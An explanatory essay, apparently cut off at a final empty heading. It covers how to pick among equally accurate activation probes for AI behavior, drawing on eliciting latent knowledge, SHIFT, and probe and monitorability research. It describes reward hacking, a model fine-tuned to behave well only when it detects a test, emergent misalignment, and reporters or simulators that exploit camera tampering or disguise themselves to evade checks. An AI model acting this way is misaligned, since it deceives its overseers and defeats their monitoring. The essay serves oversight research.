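# Choosing among equally accurate behavior detectors by tracing what feeds them

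## Why equal accuracy does not settle which detector to trust

A behavior detector is a classifier that uses an AI model's internal activity to predict whether some behavior or fact is present, such as whether the model is cheating on a task or has just made a false statement. Developers build a detector by collecting inputs for which they already know the answer, recording the model's internal activity on each one, and fitting a rule that maps the recordings to the answers. More than one rule will usually fit, so several detectors can match every labelled example and still give opposite answers on a new kind of input, often the kind someone wanted a detector for.

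One way to choose among equally accurate detectors is to trace what each one's score depends on. A model computes its output in many steps, and a detector's score depends on only some of them. A detector's provenance is the set of earlier computations that produce its score, together with the paths through which they affect it. Two detectors can give the same answers but differ in provenance if one draws on a part of the model that tracks what is true and the other draws on a part that tracks what a person would think.

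These detectors matter more now because the usual alternative, having a second model read what the first one writes as it reasons, is becoming less effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models scale, and names internal activations as another thing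 to monitor.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each. Those numbers are its activations. The model consists of layers, stages that run one after another, and in most current designs a single vector per token passes through all of them. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any point the stream is a running sum:

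*h* = *e* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Here *e* is the token's initial encoding and each *c* is what one component has added so far. "Upstream" and "downstream" mean earlier and later in this order of computation.

The simplest detector is a linear probe, which has one weight for each activation. Its score is the dot product *w*·*h*, the sum of each activation times its weight. With *h* = (2, −1, 3) and *w* = (1, 0.5, 0), the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, and the third activation makes no difference because its weight is 0. The probe's output is "present" when the score passes some threshold. Since *h* is the sum *e* + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ, the score is *w*·*e* + *w*·*c*₁ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ, so we can calculate how much each component contributes. This is only a first step toward provenance, because each component takes its own input from others upstream.

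Single activations rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find units that do. This small extra network learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites *h* as approximately *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the *f*'s at zero on any given input. Each direction *d* is a feature, and it tends to represent one recognizable property, such as French text or a calendar date. Ablation means removing a feature or component to see what changes. To ablate a feature, researchers set *f* to zero, which subtracts *f*·*d* from the stream, and run the later layers on what remains. If a detector's score drops, the feature was feeding it.

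Activations can hold information that never reaches a model's answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on judging sentences against a set of premises. The model answered yes on all 1,200 trials and so scored exactly 50 percent, while a probe on its activations got 89.8 percent of the same trials right. The paper then tested what the probe depended on, using false sentences that had the same words as the true ones but with the roles swapped. On these, a probe scored 0.915 with the premises in place, but one fitted with the premises deleted from the input scored 0.592, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe therefore used the relation between sentence and premises, not the wording alone.

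That kind of check gets harder when the rival explanation is closer to the right one. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, which is satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed. Goodfire tested whether the signal was a real concept inside the model or a spurious correlation, and one of its tests was to look up the internet passages that activated the signal most strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. This is decent evidence about the signal's topic. But any reader would recognize the passage as a story about cheating, so a detector of cheating and a detector of what looks like cheating to a reader would both respond to it.

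### The diamond and the camera

The standard illustration of this gap comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. In the example, an AI operates the many actuators of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The owner watches through a camera and cannot follow most of what the actuators do. The AI uses the footage so far to predict what the camera will show under different sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it, and the owner sees the same picture either way.

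To predict the footage that follows tampering, though, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A reporter is a detector in the sense used above. People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in scenes they cannot follow.

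Two different reporters would pass that training. Suppose the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables that depend on one another, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the diamond in the predictor's variables, checks whether it is in the vault or in a robber's pack, and reports the result. The *human simulator* ignores the predictor's variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the action sequence alone, and reports that.

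On every training scene the person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. The harm from ending up with the simulator goes beyond missed thefts, because a vault AI that selects its plans by the simulator's answers gains from any tampering good enough to fool a person.

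### Four variables

The story reduces to a small constructed model in which every variable is 0 or 1:

- *W* is the state of the world: 1 if the diamond is present.
- *T* is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera to make it show a diamond.
- *O* is the observation: 1 if the camera shows a diamond. It does so when there is a diamond to show or when someone has tampered with it, so *O* = max(*W*, *T*).
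- *B* is what a human viewer believes. The viewer trusts the camera, so *B* = *O*.

A detector that reads *W* is the direct translator, and one that reads *B* is the human simulator.

| *W* (diamond present) | *T* (camera tampered with) | *O* (camera shows diamond) | *B* (human believes diamond present) | Detector reading *W* | Detector reading *B* | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent | absent | yes |
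| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | present | present | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | absent | present | **no** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | present | present | yes |

When *T* = 0, *B* equals *W*, so the detectors must agree. They disagree only when the camera has been tampered with and the diamond is gone. If the camera has been tampered with but the diamond is still there (*T* = 1, *W* = 1), the camera shows a diamond and the viewer is right by luck. Adding tampered scenes to the training data therefore doesn't help distinguish the detectors if the diamond stays in place in all of them. Inputs on which all the candidate detectors agree are called ambiguous data.

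The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one entry in its contest for solutions to the ELK problem. The entry starts from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe (*W* = 1, *T* = 0) and one where the camera has been hacked and the diamond stolen (*W* = 0, *T* = 1). The human simulator must give the same answer in both.

Even accuracy measured over all four cases can hide the difference. If the bad case occurs once in ten thousand scenes, the human simulator is right 99.99 percent of the time, and its errors are the thefts that nobody notices.

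The problem is worse for a linear probe, because infinitely many weightings can fit the data equally well. Take a model with two activations, *h* = (*W*, *B*). The weights (1, 0) give the direct translator and (0, 1) the human simulator, but as long as *W* = *B*, any weights (*a*, 1 − *a*) produce a score of *aW* + (1 − *a*)*W* = *W* and fit the data perfectly. In the bad case, where *W* = 0 and *B* = 1, the score is 1 − *a*. The fitting procedure determines *a* for reasons unrelated to the truth. Many procedures favor small weights, which give more influence to whichever variable the model stores in larger numbers. Suppose *h* = (*W*, 3*B*). The smallest weights that fit the ambiguous data are then (0.1, 0.3). In the bad case they give a score of 0.9, so the probe confidently reports a diamond that is no longer there.

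Probes fitted to real models also point in different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three standard probes for which of two conflicting instructions a language model will follow. At their best layers they reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. These accuracies are not equal, but all three probes separated the classes, and they did so along directions that had little in common. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.022 between a probe built from the difference of the two class averages and a version of it that corrects for correlations among activations. It averaged 0.069 between the uncorrected probe and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected probe and logistic regression. The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether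 they draw on the same computation, because the corrected and uncorrected probes are almost perpendicular even though both come from the same class averages.

### Behaviorally identical classifiers

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks turned the choice between such detectors into a defined problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024). Let *D* be the distribution of all the inputs that matter for the task, and let *D*ₐ be its ambiguous part. Two classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are behaviorally identical on *D*ₐ if

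*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* drawn from *D*ₐ.

Only one of the two classifiers, *C*₁ and *C*₂, reaches its outputs in the intended way. The task is to determine which is more accurate on the whole of *D*. The investigator may draw samples from *D*ₐ and inspect the classifiers' hidden states on them, but never gets a labelled example on which the two classifiers disagree.

In the hard version, the investigator has no classification inputs from outside *D*ₐ. In the relaxed version, the investigator has such inputs, including ones on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them. Both versions allow unlabelled data from elsewhere, such as the underlying model's training text. Marks is unsure that anyone will have many inputs on which the classifiers disagree in practice, and so would rather see progress on the hard version.

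In the vault, the relaxed version means seeing scenes with *W* = 0 and *T* = 1, where one detector reports "absent" and the other "present", without being told which is right. The hard version might mean seeing only scenes with *T* = 0. *W* and *B* always have the same value in those scenes, so a detector's score correlates equally well with both, and the values can't show which one it follows. But *T* is an input to *B* and not to *W*, even in scenes where *T* = 0. If a model computes *W* and *B* separately, an investigator can look for a connection from the tampering computation to whatever feeds each detector, without ever seeing a successful theft.

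Marks had a working example of the procedure, using a small classifier that had learned to detect gender instead of profession. But Marks expected the same procedure to fail to separate truth from belief, because a feature for "true" may be as hard to distinguish from a feature for "true according to smart humans" as the two detectors were originally.

### More labels of the same kind

Collecting more data from the ambiguous region does not help choose between the two classifiers. Training compares classifiers by total loss, which sums one term per example, and each term depends only on the classifier's output and the label. If every example comes from *D*ₐ, the two classifiers give the same output on each, so their total losses are equal however many examples there are. Bayesian updating does not help either. Each new label is equally probable whichever classifier is right, so the odds do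 not change.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about tests of whole models. If two hypotheses about what governs a model's behavior imply the same distribution of test results, no rule that uses only those results can tell them apart. A finite set of tests can at best narrow the hypotheses to a group that all predict the observed results. The theorem concerns models that can detect signs of being tested. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to diverge when the same intent was only implicit. Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs to do better, which could include internal signals.

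In the four-variable model, one correct label for a scene with *W* = 0 and *T* = 1 settles which detector to trust. That label is hard to get, because the person at the camera will write "present", which counts in favor of the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues considered using better-informed labellers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene using their knowledge of the trick. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, checks those, and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is right and the observer is wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer fails in training, but one that simulates a more diligent observer who checks all hundred flaws does not. Giving the operator AI assistants that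 extend human knowledge would make more of these simulators fail, but not one that imitates the best-informed person the training budget can produce. That simulator misses only the tampering that no such person would understand.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is not obvious which reporter training would produce, and they found it plausible at first sight that it would produce the direct translator. But while each improvement in the labels reduces the number of cases where the two reporters disagree, such improvements are not guaranteed to eliminate them all. In the cases that remain, anyone choosing between the reporters must go by how they work internally.

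## A complete example: a job classifier that was reading gender

Sam Marks's working example, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), is a classifier that was supposed to tell professors from nurses but mostly told men from women. Marks and colleagues discovered this, which nobody could have learned from the training labels, by looking at the features that fed the classifier. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), lists the features that drive a classifier and removes the ones a person judges irrelevant to the task. A 2025 conference version of the paper repeats the original results and adds a larger model.

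### Two sets of biographies

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues took two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every answer right by following either the job or the gender. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so it shows which signal a classifier follows. The team held it back for the final test.

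The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The team ran each ambiguous biography through the model, averaged the next-to-last layer's activations over all the tokens, and fitted the probe to those averages. On the balanced set, the probe's answers matched the profession label 61.9 percent of the time and the gender label 87.4 percent.

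For a male professor or a female nurse, the probe's answer can match both the profession and gender labels, but for a male nurse or a female professor, it always matches exactly one. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 150 percent, and here they add up to 149.3. So the probe made almost no mistakes on the kinds of biography it had trained on, and on the other kinds its answer matched gender about three times in four.

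### Finding and reading the features

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the tokens' initial encodings and on the outputs of the components in every layer. For each feature, they wanted to know how much the probe's loss would change if they set the feature's activation *f* to zero. Measuring this directly means rerunning the model once per feature, and each dictionary has 64 features for every activation it rewrites. They estimated the change from the slope of the loss instead:

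change in loss ≈ slope × (0 − *f*)

Suppose *f* = 4 and the slope is −0.05, meaning the loss falls by 0.05 for each unit that *f* rises. Setting *f* to zero would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.2, so the probe would do worse without this feature. A single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to work out how each part of a network affects the loss) gives the slope for every feature at once. This method is a fast approximation to patching, in which researchers change the activation and measure the effect. The estimate is inaccurate when the loss curves between *f* and zero, so the team averaged the slope at ten points along the way. They then added up each feature's effect over the tokens of a biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose effect passed a threshold.

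All of this used only the ambiguous set, whose labels are enough to determine whether the probe uses a feature, but not whether it should.

Next, Marks and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the passages in a large general text collection where it was most active, and at the tokens it made the model more likely to predict. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. Many of the others only detected gendered pronouns or names. In total, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

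The general text collection surely mentions some male nurses, so it may supply the missing evidence and make the test closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one. This probably matters little here, because someone who read only the ambiguous biographies would still notice that a feature was active on "she" and "her". They could not strictly rule out that the feature responds to "she" only when "she" refers to a nurse, but that would be a strange feature for a model to have.

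Marks and colleagues could tell the probe had failed because 55 of its 67 features were irrelevant, and they didn't need labelled examples of male nurses to find this out. With two candidate probes, an investigator could have listed the features of each and picked the one whose features were about work. Marks and colleagues had only one probe, so they repaired it.

### Removing the features and retraining

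To repair the probe, they set the 55 features to zero inside the model. Profession accuracy on the balanced set rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Gender accuracy fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to the score of about 50 percent expected from a probe that ignored gender.

They then retrained the probe on the same ambiguous biographies, using activations from the model with the gender features removed. These biographies had originally taught the probe to follow gender, but without those features, profession is the main signal left that fits the labels, just as *W* would be in the vault model without *B*. Retraining brought profession accuracy to 93.1 percent, matching a probe trained on balanced data with correct labels, and gender accuracy fell a little further, to 52.0 percent.

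The 2025 version repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. This time the team judged 43 of the 46 features on the list irrelevant. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of job and gender. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
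|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Probe on similarity to 20 job keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
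| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Removing random features did nothing, so the choice of features matters. Neurons, the model's own individual activations, worked poorly in place of features. The researchers could not interpret them well enough to judge them, and the neurons most responsible for gender, which they found using the balanced data, were also useful for profession. On Pythia, the 55 features that people picked by judgement gave the same profession accuracy as 55 that the team picked using the balanced set's gender labels, and higher accuracy on the worst group (76.0 against 62.9).

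Gemma's results before retraining were much weaker. Removing 43 of 46 features took out gender but also damaged the probe. By the same arithmetic as before, its accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6 to 77.5 percent. The simple keyword probe, which uses only a biography's similarity to words like "hospital" and "tenure", did better than SHIFT at this stage. Retraining fixed the damage. An investigator without a balanced set could have spotted the problem, because it also shows up on the ambiguous data.

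The Gemma experiment also had a more favorable setup. Probes from many of its layers were equally accurate on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues picked the layer where the original probe generalized worst, using the balanced set for this choice only. They wanted the most room for improvement, which is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means that the 67.7 percent is not typical of Gemma probes. They also left in place some features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text, which can have large effects on the model's output and which nobody could interpret.

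### Replacing the human judge

Reading features by hand is slow, so later work tried to automate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the model received the five passages where the feature was most active and the five tokens that the feature most promoted, and it rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. It often gave 0 to related features, so the team counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. The team also labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt. People find it easy to tell gender from profession, but the model's agreement with the human labels after these adjustments was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

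The aim of this work was to compare dictionaries, on the theory that a good one should let someone remove gender cleanly. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the Pythia probe above, before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Scores with and without the language model's judgements correlated at 0.81, so the judge made only a modest difference to the ranking. As a shortcut that needs no judge, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a second probe to detect gender and removed the features that contributed most to its predictions. This is a good way to test a dictionary but not to choose between detectors, because anyone with gender labels already knows what to look for and could use those labels to test the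 original probe directly.

In an appendix, the researchers describe training probes on male professors and female nurses using Gemma-2-2B. The probes mostly learned profession, with accuracy on balanced data of 86 percent for profession and 64 percent for gender. This was the reverse of the Pythia result, so they removed profession information to improve gender classification. The result also depended on batch size, the number of examples processed before each adjustment in training. With the same data and labels, large batches produced a probe that picked up very little gender, while smaller batches gave a more even mixture. A developer who picks a batch size for convenience may therefore also be choosing what the detector reads, without any sign of it in the training accuracy.

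*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test as one of eight measures for comparing more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. For most designs, larger dictionaries did worse, even though they have more features with which to separate gender from everything else. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, removing the same number of features eliminated less of the unwanted signal, across a range of numbers removed. The suggested cause is that large dictionaries split a concept into many narrower ones. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails on 5 percent of them because another feature covers them instead. Either would be a problem for someone working from a list like the one in SHIFT, because removing every feature that looks like gender could still leave some gender information behind. The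 Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size and scored best on this test with Gemma-2-2B. Its advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, moves the removal into training. Researchers find directions in the model's activations that represent concepts they do not want it to use, then remove those directions throughout fine-tuning so the model has to learn the task by other means. They tested it on emergent misalignment, among other problems. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data. This is a bigger claim than any from the biographies experiment, but the method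 still depends on a person recognizing the unwanted concept.

### A simpler way to get the same result

SHIFT apparently didn't need any of this machinery for the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues reran the Pythia experiment and varied which features they removed. Profession accuracy was 59 percent with nothing removed, 88 percent with features removed throughout the model, and 86 percent with features removed only from the tokens' initial encodings. At that stage the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so a feature can respond only to which token is present, such as "she" or "Mrs".

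In 2025, critics tested this further by splitting up the 55 features that SHIFT removed. Ten came from the initial encodings and were about single words. Removing only those 10 worked better than removing only the other 45. Profession accuracy was 85.6 percent instead of 84 percent, and accuracy for the worst group was 72.3 percent instead of 58.5 percent.

The critics then dropped the dictionary. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. At an early layer of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy on balanced data and 89.2 percent on the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. At the layer SHIFT had used, it reached only 86.5 percent. With another model, a probe trained after the same deletions reached 92.7 percent using only the averaged initial encodings, which require almost none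 of the model's computation.

The critics thought the dataset was too easy to show whether SHIFT is a good method, but they didn't think this showed it was a bad one. They wanted to see SHIFT tried on distinctions that matter for safety, such as whether a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) is responding to correctness or to flattery.

This seems right, though SHIFT still has one advantage. Someone has to suspect gender before they can delete the gendered words, whereas Marks and colleagues could have started with no idea what was wrong and found it by reading the list. There is little evidence on whether SHIFT would still work where deleting words fails. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90 percent on Pythia by removing features from a single dictionary of a newer type, late in the model, which shows that SHIFT does not have to operate on the words themselves. But a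 late feature may only carry the information that the biography said "she", in which case removing it amounts to deleting the word. Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, where the product category is entangled with whether the reviewer liked the product. Sentiment is harder to delete word by word, so comparing SHIFT with word deletion on those reviews would tell us more.

### Recognizable on sight

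The features in the biographies experiment were unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked people, mostly machine learning researchers, to rate the interpretability of Pythia features from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, those that mattered most to a grammar task averaged 62.3, and those that mattered most to the biographies probe averaged 81.5.

They were also easy to judge. A feature that is active on "she", "née" and women's names is clearly about gender rather than profession, so the person reading the list didn't need to know how the model worked or what fed each feature. Features for truth and for human belief may be much harder to tell apart.

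## When the source of a detector's signal separates truth from human belief

In the biographies experiment, a bad source was easy to recognize in advance, because a job classifier shouldn't depend on the word "she". The SmartVault's two reporters are harder to judge. One draws on where the diamond is and the other on what a viewer would conclude, but inside the model both may look like computations about a diamond in a vault. Before anyone can use the reporters' sources as evidence, someone has to work out whether those sources must differ and, if so, how.

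### What should feed what

The case for looking inside the model has grown stronger since 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models training as a graph of chance events, an agent's decisions and the score that training rewards. In the paper, an agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally however the probabilities in its environment shift. An evaluator rewards the agent's answers when they match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent reproduces the evaluator's guesses. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the guesses, as long as the training procedure doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others.

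Because of that proviso, the theorem does not cover a procedure that prefers one agent to another because of how it computes its answers, since such a procedure is not indifferent. The procedure might still fail. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not have to find the agent's variables first.

Networks that behave alike can differ inside. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that ten training runs of a language model produced comparably accurate networks, but some did one task with a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), some with two, and some with at least three. Establishing such a difference takes a lot of data. Near the threshold between true and false, estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims 38 percent of the time.

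The variable *T*, whether someone has tampered with the camera, should distinguish the truth detector from the belief detector. But which detector *T* should feed depends on how the model gets its information.

The SmartVault's predictor works forward, from actions to footage, so *T* feeds *B* and not *W*, as in the four-variable model.

Suppose a model receives finished footage and has to infer what happened. The viewer's belief follows from the footage alone, but the model's best estimate of *W* also needs *T*, because footage from a hacked camera is no evidence of a diamond. Here *T* feeds the estimate of *W* and not *B*. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If training rewards the AI for being right about the weather itself, a capable AI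 that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. Its answer depends on the fault, whereas an AI that repeats what the station's report would lead a person to believe doesn't need to know about the fault.

| Connection | Model predicts forward from actions | Model infers backward from footage |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering → world-state computation | no | yes |
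| Tampering → belief computation | yes, through the predicted footage | no, if the viewer is unaware of it |
| Footage → world-state computation | no | yes |
| Footage → belief computation | yes | yes |

An investigator who simply distrusted every detector connected to tampering would choose correctly in the forward model but wrongly in the backward one. A language model reading a story about a burglary may well work partly forward and partly backward, so the investigator has to decide which pattern to expect from that model before looking at the detectors.

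### Preferring the detector that reads earlier

Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid that work by finding a general property that would count against a human simulator. Their simplest ideas were to penalize complexity or computing time, since simulating a person's reasoning seems harder than looking up an answer. But the difficulty of simulating a person depends on how complicated the person's picture of the world is, while the difficulty of translation grows with the complexity of the predictor's picture. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, even counting the people in it means summarizing a huge number of variables. Once the predictor's picture is complex enough, simulating the person is easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues thought the time penalty was more promising, because a translator may be able to reuse inferences that the predictor has already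 made.

They then turned to what the reporter reads. The predicted footage is the last thing the predictor computes, so it seems suspicious if a reporter depends on it. A direct translator should read the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes on the way to the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and charging it for all the computation that went into them. A reporter could dodge that charge by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself, so they added a charge for the reporter's own computation. Training would then minimize something like

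answering loss + *α* × (predictor's work on what the reporter reads) + *β* × (reporter's own work)

where *α* and *β* set the size of the two penalties. The effect is similar to attaching a detector at every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that gives the right answers.

In their example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips where the viewer can see it. Suppose the predictor simulates the evening in 100 equal steps, with the theft at step 40 and the rip at step 90. The direct translator can answer "absent" after 40 steps. The human simulator's answer depends on whether the viewer ever sees a clue, so it needs all 100 steps, and a penalty on computation would favor the direct translator.

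Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to their own proposal, which depends on a more competent robber:

1. The predictor is so large that every further variable is expensive. The cheapest reporter reads from the beginning and stops as soon as what it has read settles the answer.
2. An honest reporter answers "present" only once it has established that the diamond will be in the room. A dishonest one stops once it has established either that the diamond will be in the room or that the viewer will believe so. The looser rule never takes longer, and sometimes it is quicker.
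3. If the looser rule saves work on some training scenes and causes no errors there, training favors it. Scenes where someone hacks the camera but the diamond stays put (*T* = 1, *W* = 1) would be enough.
4. After training, a robber hacks the camera at step 20, so skillfully that no viewer will ever get a clue. The robber will take the diamond only if the theft can go undetected, and whether that happens is not settled until step 40.
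5. At step 20 it is already certain what the viewer will believe. The dishonest reporter answers "present" and reads no further. It pays for 20 steps, and the honest reporter pays for 40.

The proposal fails because it uses "upstream" as a proxy for "about the diamond", and a competent robber can separate the two. It also assumes that the predictor computes events in roughly the order they happen, which the layers of a language model need not do. In a model that infers backward from footage, preferring detectors that read from earlier layers favors the detector of human belief from the start, because the viewer's belief follows directly from the footage, while the truth takes more computation to infer.

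### Rationing what the reporter can read

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. The judges awarded a prize when they thought a proposal solved every counterexample the center had published so far. A winning proposal could still fail on a new counterexample, and the center's write-up gives one for each family of winners.

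Several entries limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could use. The idea was that a translator and a simulator need different activations, so a limit might leave enough for one and too little for the other. The Alignment Research Center sorted these entries by who or what chooses the activations.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the problem posed by the competent robber can recur. Sometimes it takes fewer activations to determine what the viewer will believe than to determine what is true, and on those inputs a limit on how many the reporter reads favors the simulator. One variant trained another network to predict the footage from the activations the reporter had read, and penalized the reporter if that network succeeded. This variant has the same weakness, because the set of activations with the lowest penalty can also be one that reveals what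 the viewer will believe but not what is true.

If the designers fix the set of activations in advance, they have to know where the predictor stores each kind of fact. A predictor might keep a running list of claims in some internal language, and each claim's place on the list might depend on what else the predictor had detected and in what order. No fixed set of activations would then contain the diamond's location every time.

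The remaining option is to give many reporters random sets of activations and hope that some sets allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 100 particular activations and simulation needs three others. Each set has to keep nearly every activation to have a fair chance of including all 100. If it keeps each one with probability 0.99, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. But it also includes the three needed for simulation with probability 0.99³, or about 97 percent, so almost every reporter that could translate could also simulate.

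Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state first, to remove the information a reporter would need to guess the viewer's opinion. The center objected that a person's own picture of the world is an excellent compression, because it drops everything in the predictor that means nothing to people but keeps their mistakes. The center was unsure whether anyone could compute such a compression in practice, and thought the idea did make a bad reporter's job harder.

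Another group of entries rewarded reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. The human simulator gives the same answer for any two worlds with identical footage, so this dependence might indicate a translator. But a cheating reporter can also earn the reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. It works out which worlds a viewer would consider possible, uses the random number to pick one, and answers as if that world were real. Ablating the upstream activations it reads would change its answers, but those answers are still unrelated to where the diamond is. A connection from a world-state computation to a detector is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the detector's answer also changes in the right direction when the state of the world changes.

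### Looking for a model of a person

A human simulator has to contain some description of how people think, so one could try to detect it by looking for that description. Entrants suggested three tests. Researchers could train a second network to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, measure how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted human behavior well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a model already known to predict people.

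All three need a measure of "predicting people" other than accuracy on the training questions, because both reporters answer those well. One possibility is to test predictions of what people say when they are unsure, since the training data leaves those cases out. Another is to test predictions of how confident people are.

The center answered that any program has more complicated versions that give the same outputs but are hard to adapt for another purpose. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, a disguised simulator can also take less, and it would pass all three tests. The argument doesn't depend on a particular method of disguise, and simple methods would be enough to defeat the proposed tests. Finding a model of a person inside a detector would still be good evidence against it, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence in its favor.

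This objection is less serious for a linear probe than for the reporters in the contest, which can do a lot of computing. A probe only takes a weighted sum, so it can't simulate a human. If its score follows human belief, the underlying model must already have computed that belief or something correlated with it, such as what the camera shows, and an investigator can look for that computation in the model. There is no obvious reason for the computation to be disguised unless someone has trained the model to evade probes.

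### Asking the reporter what to change

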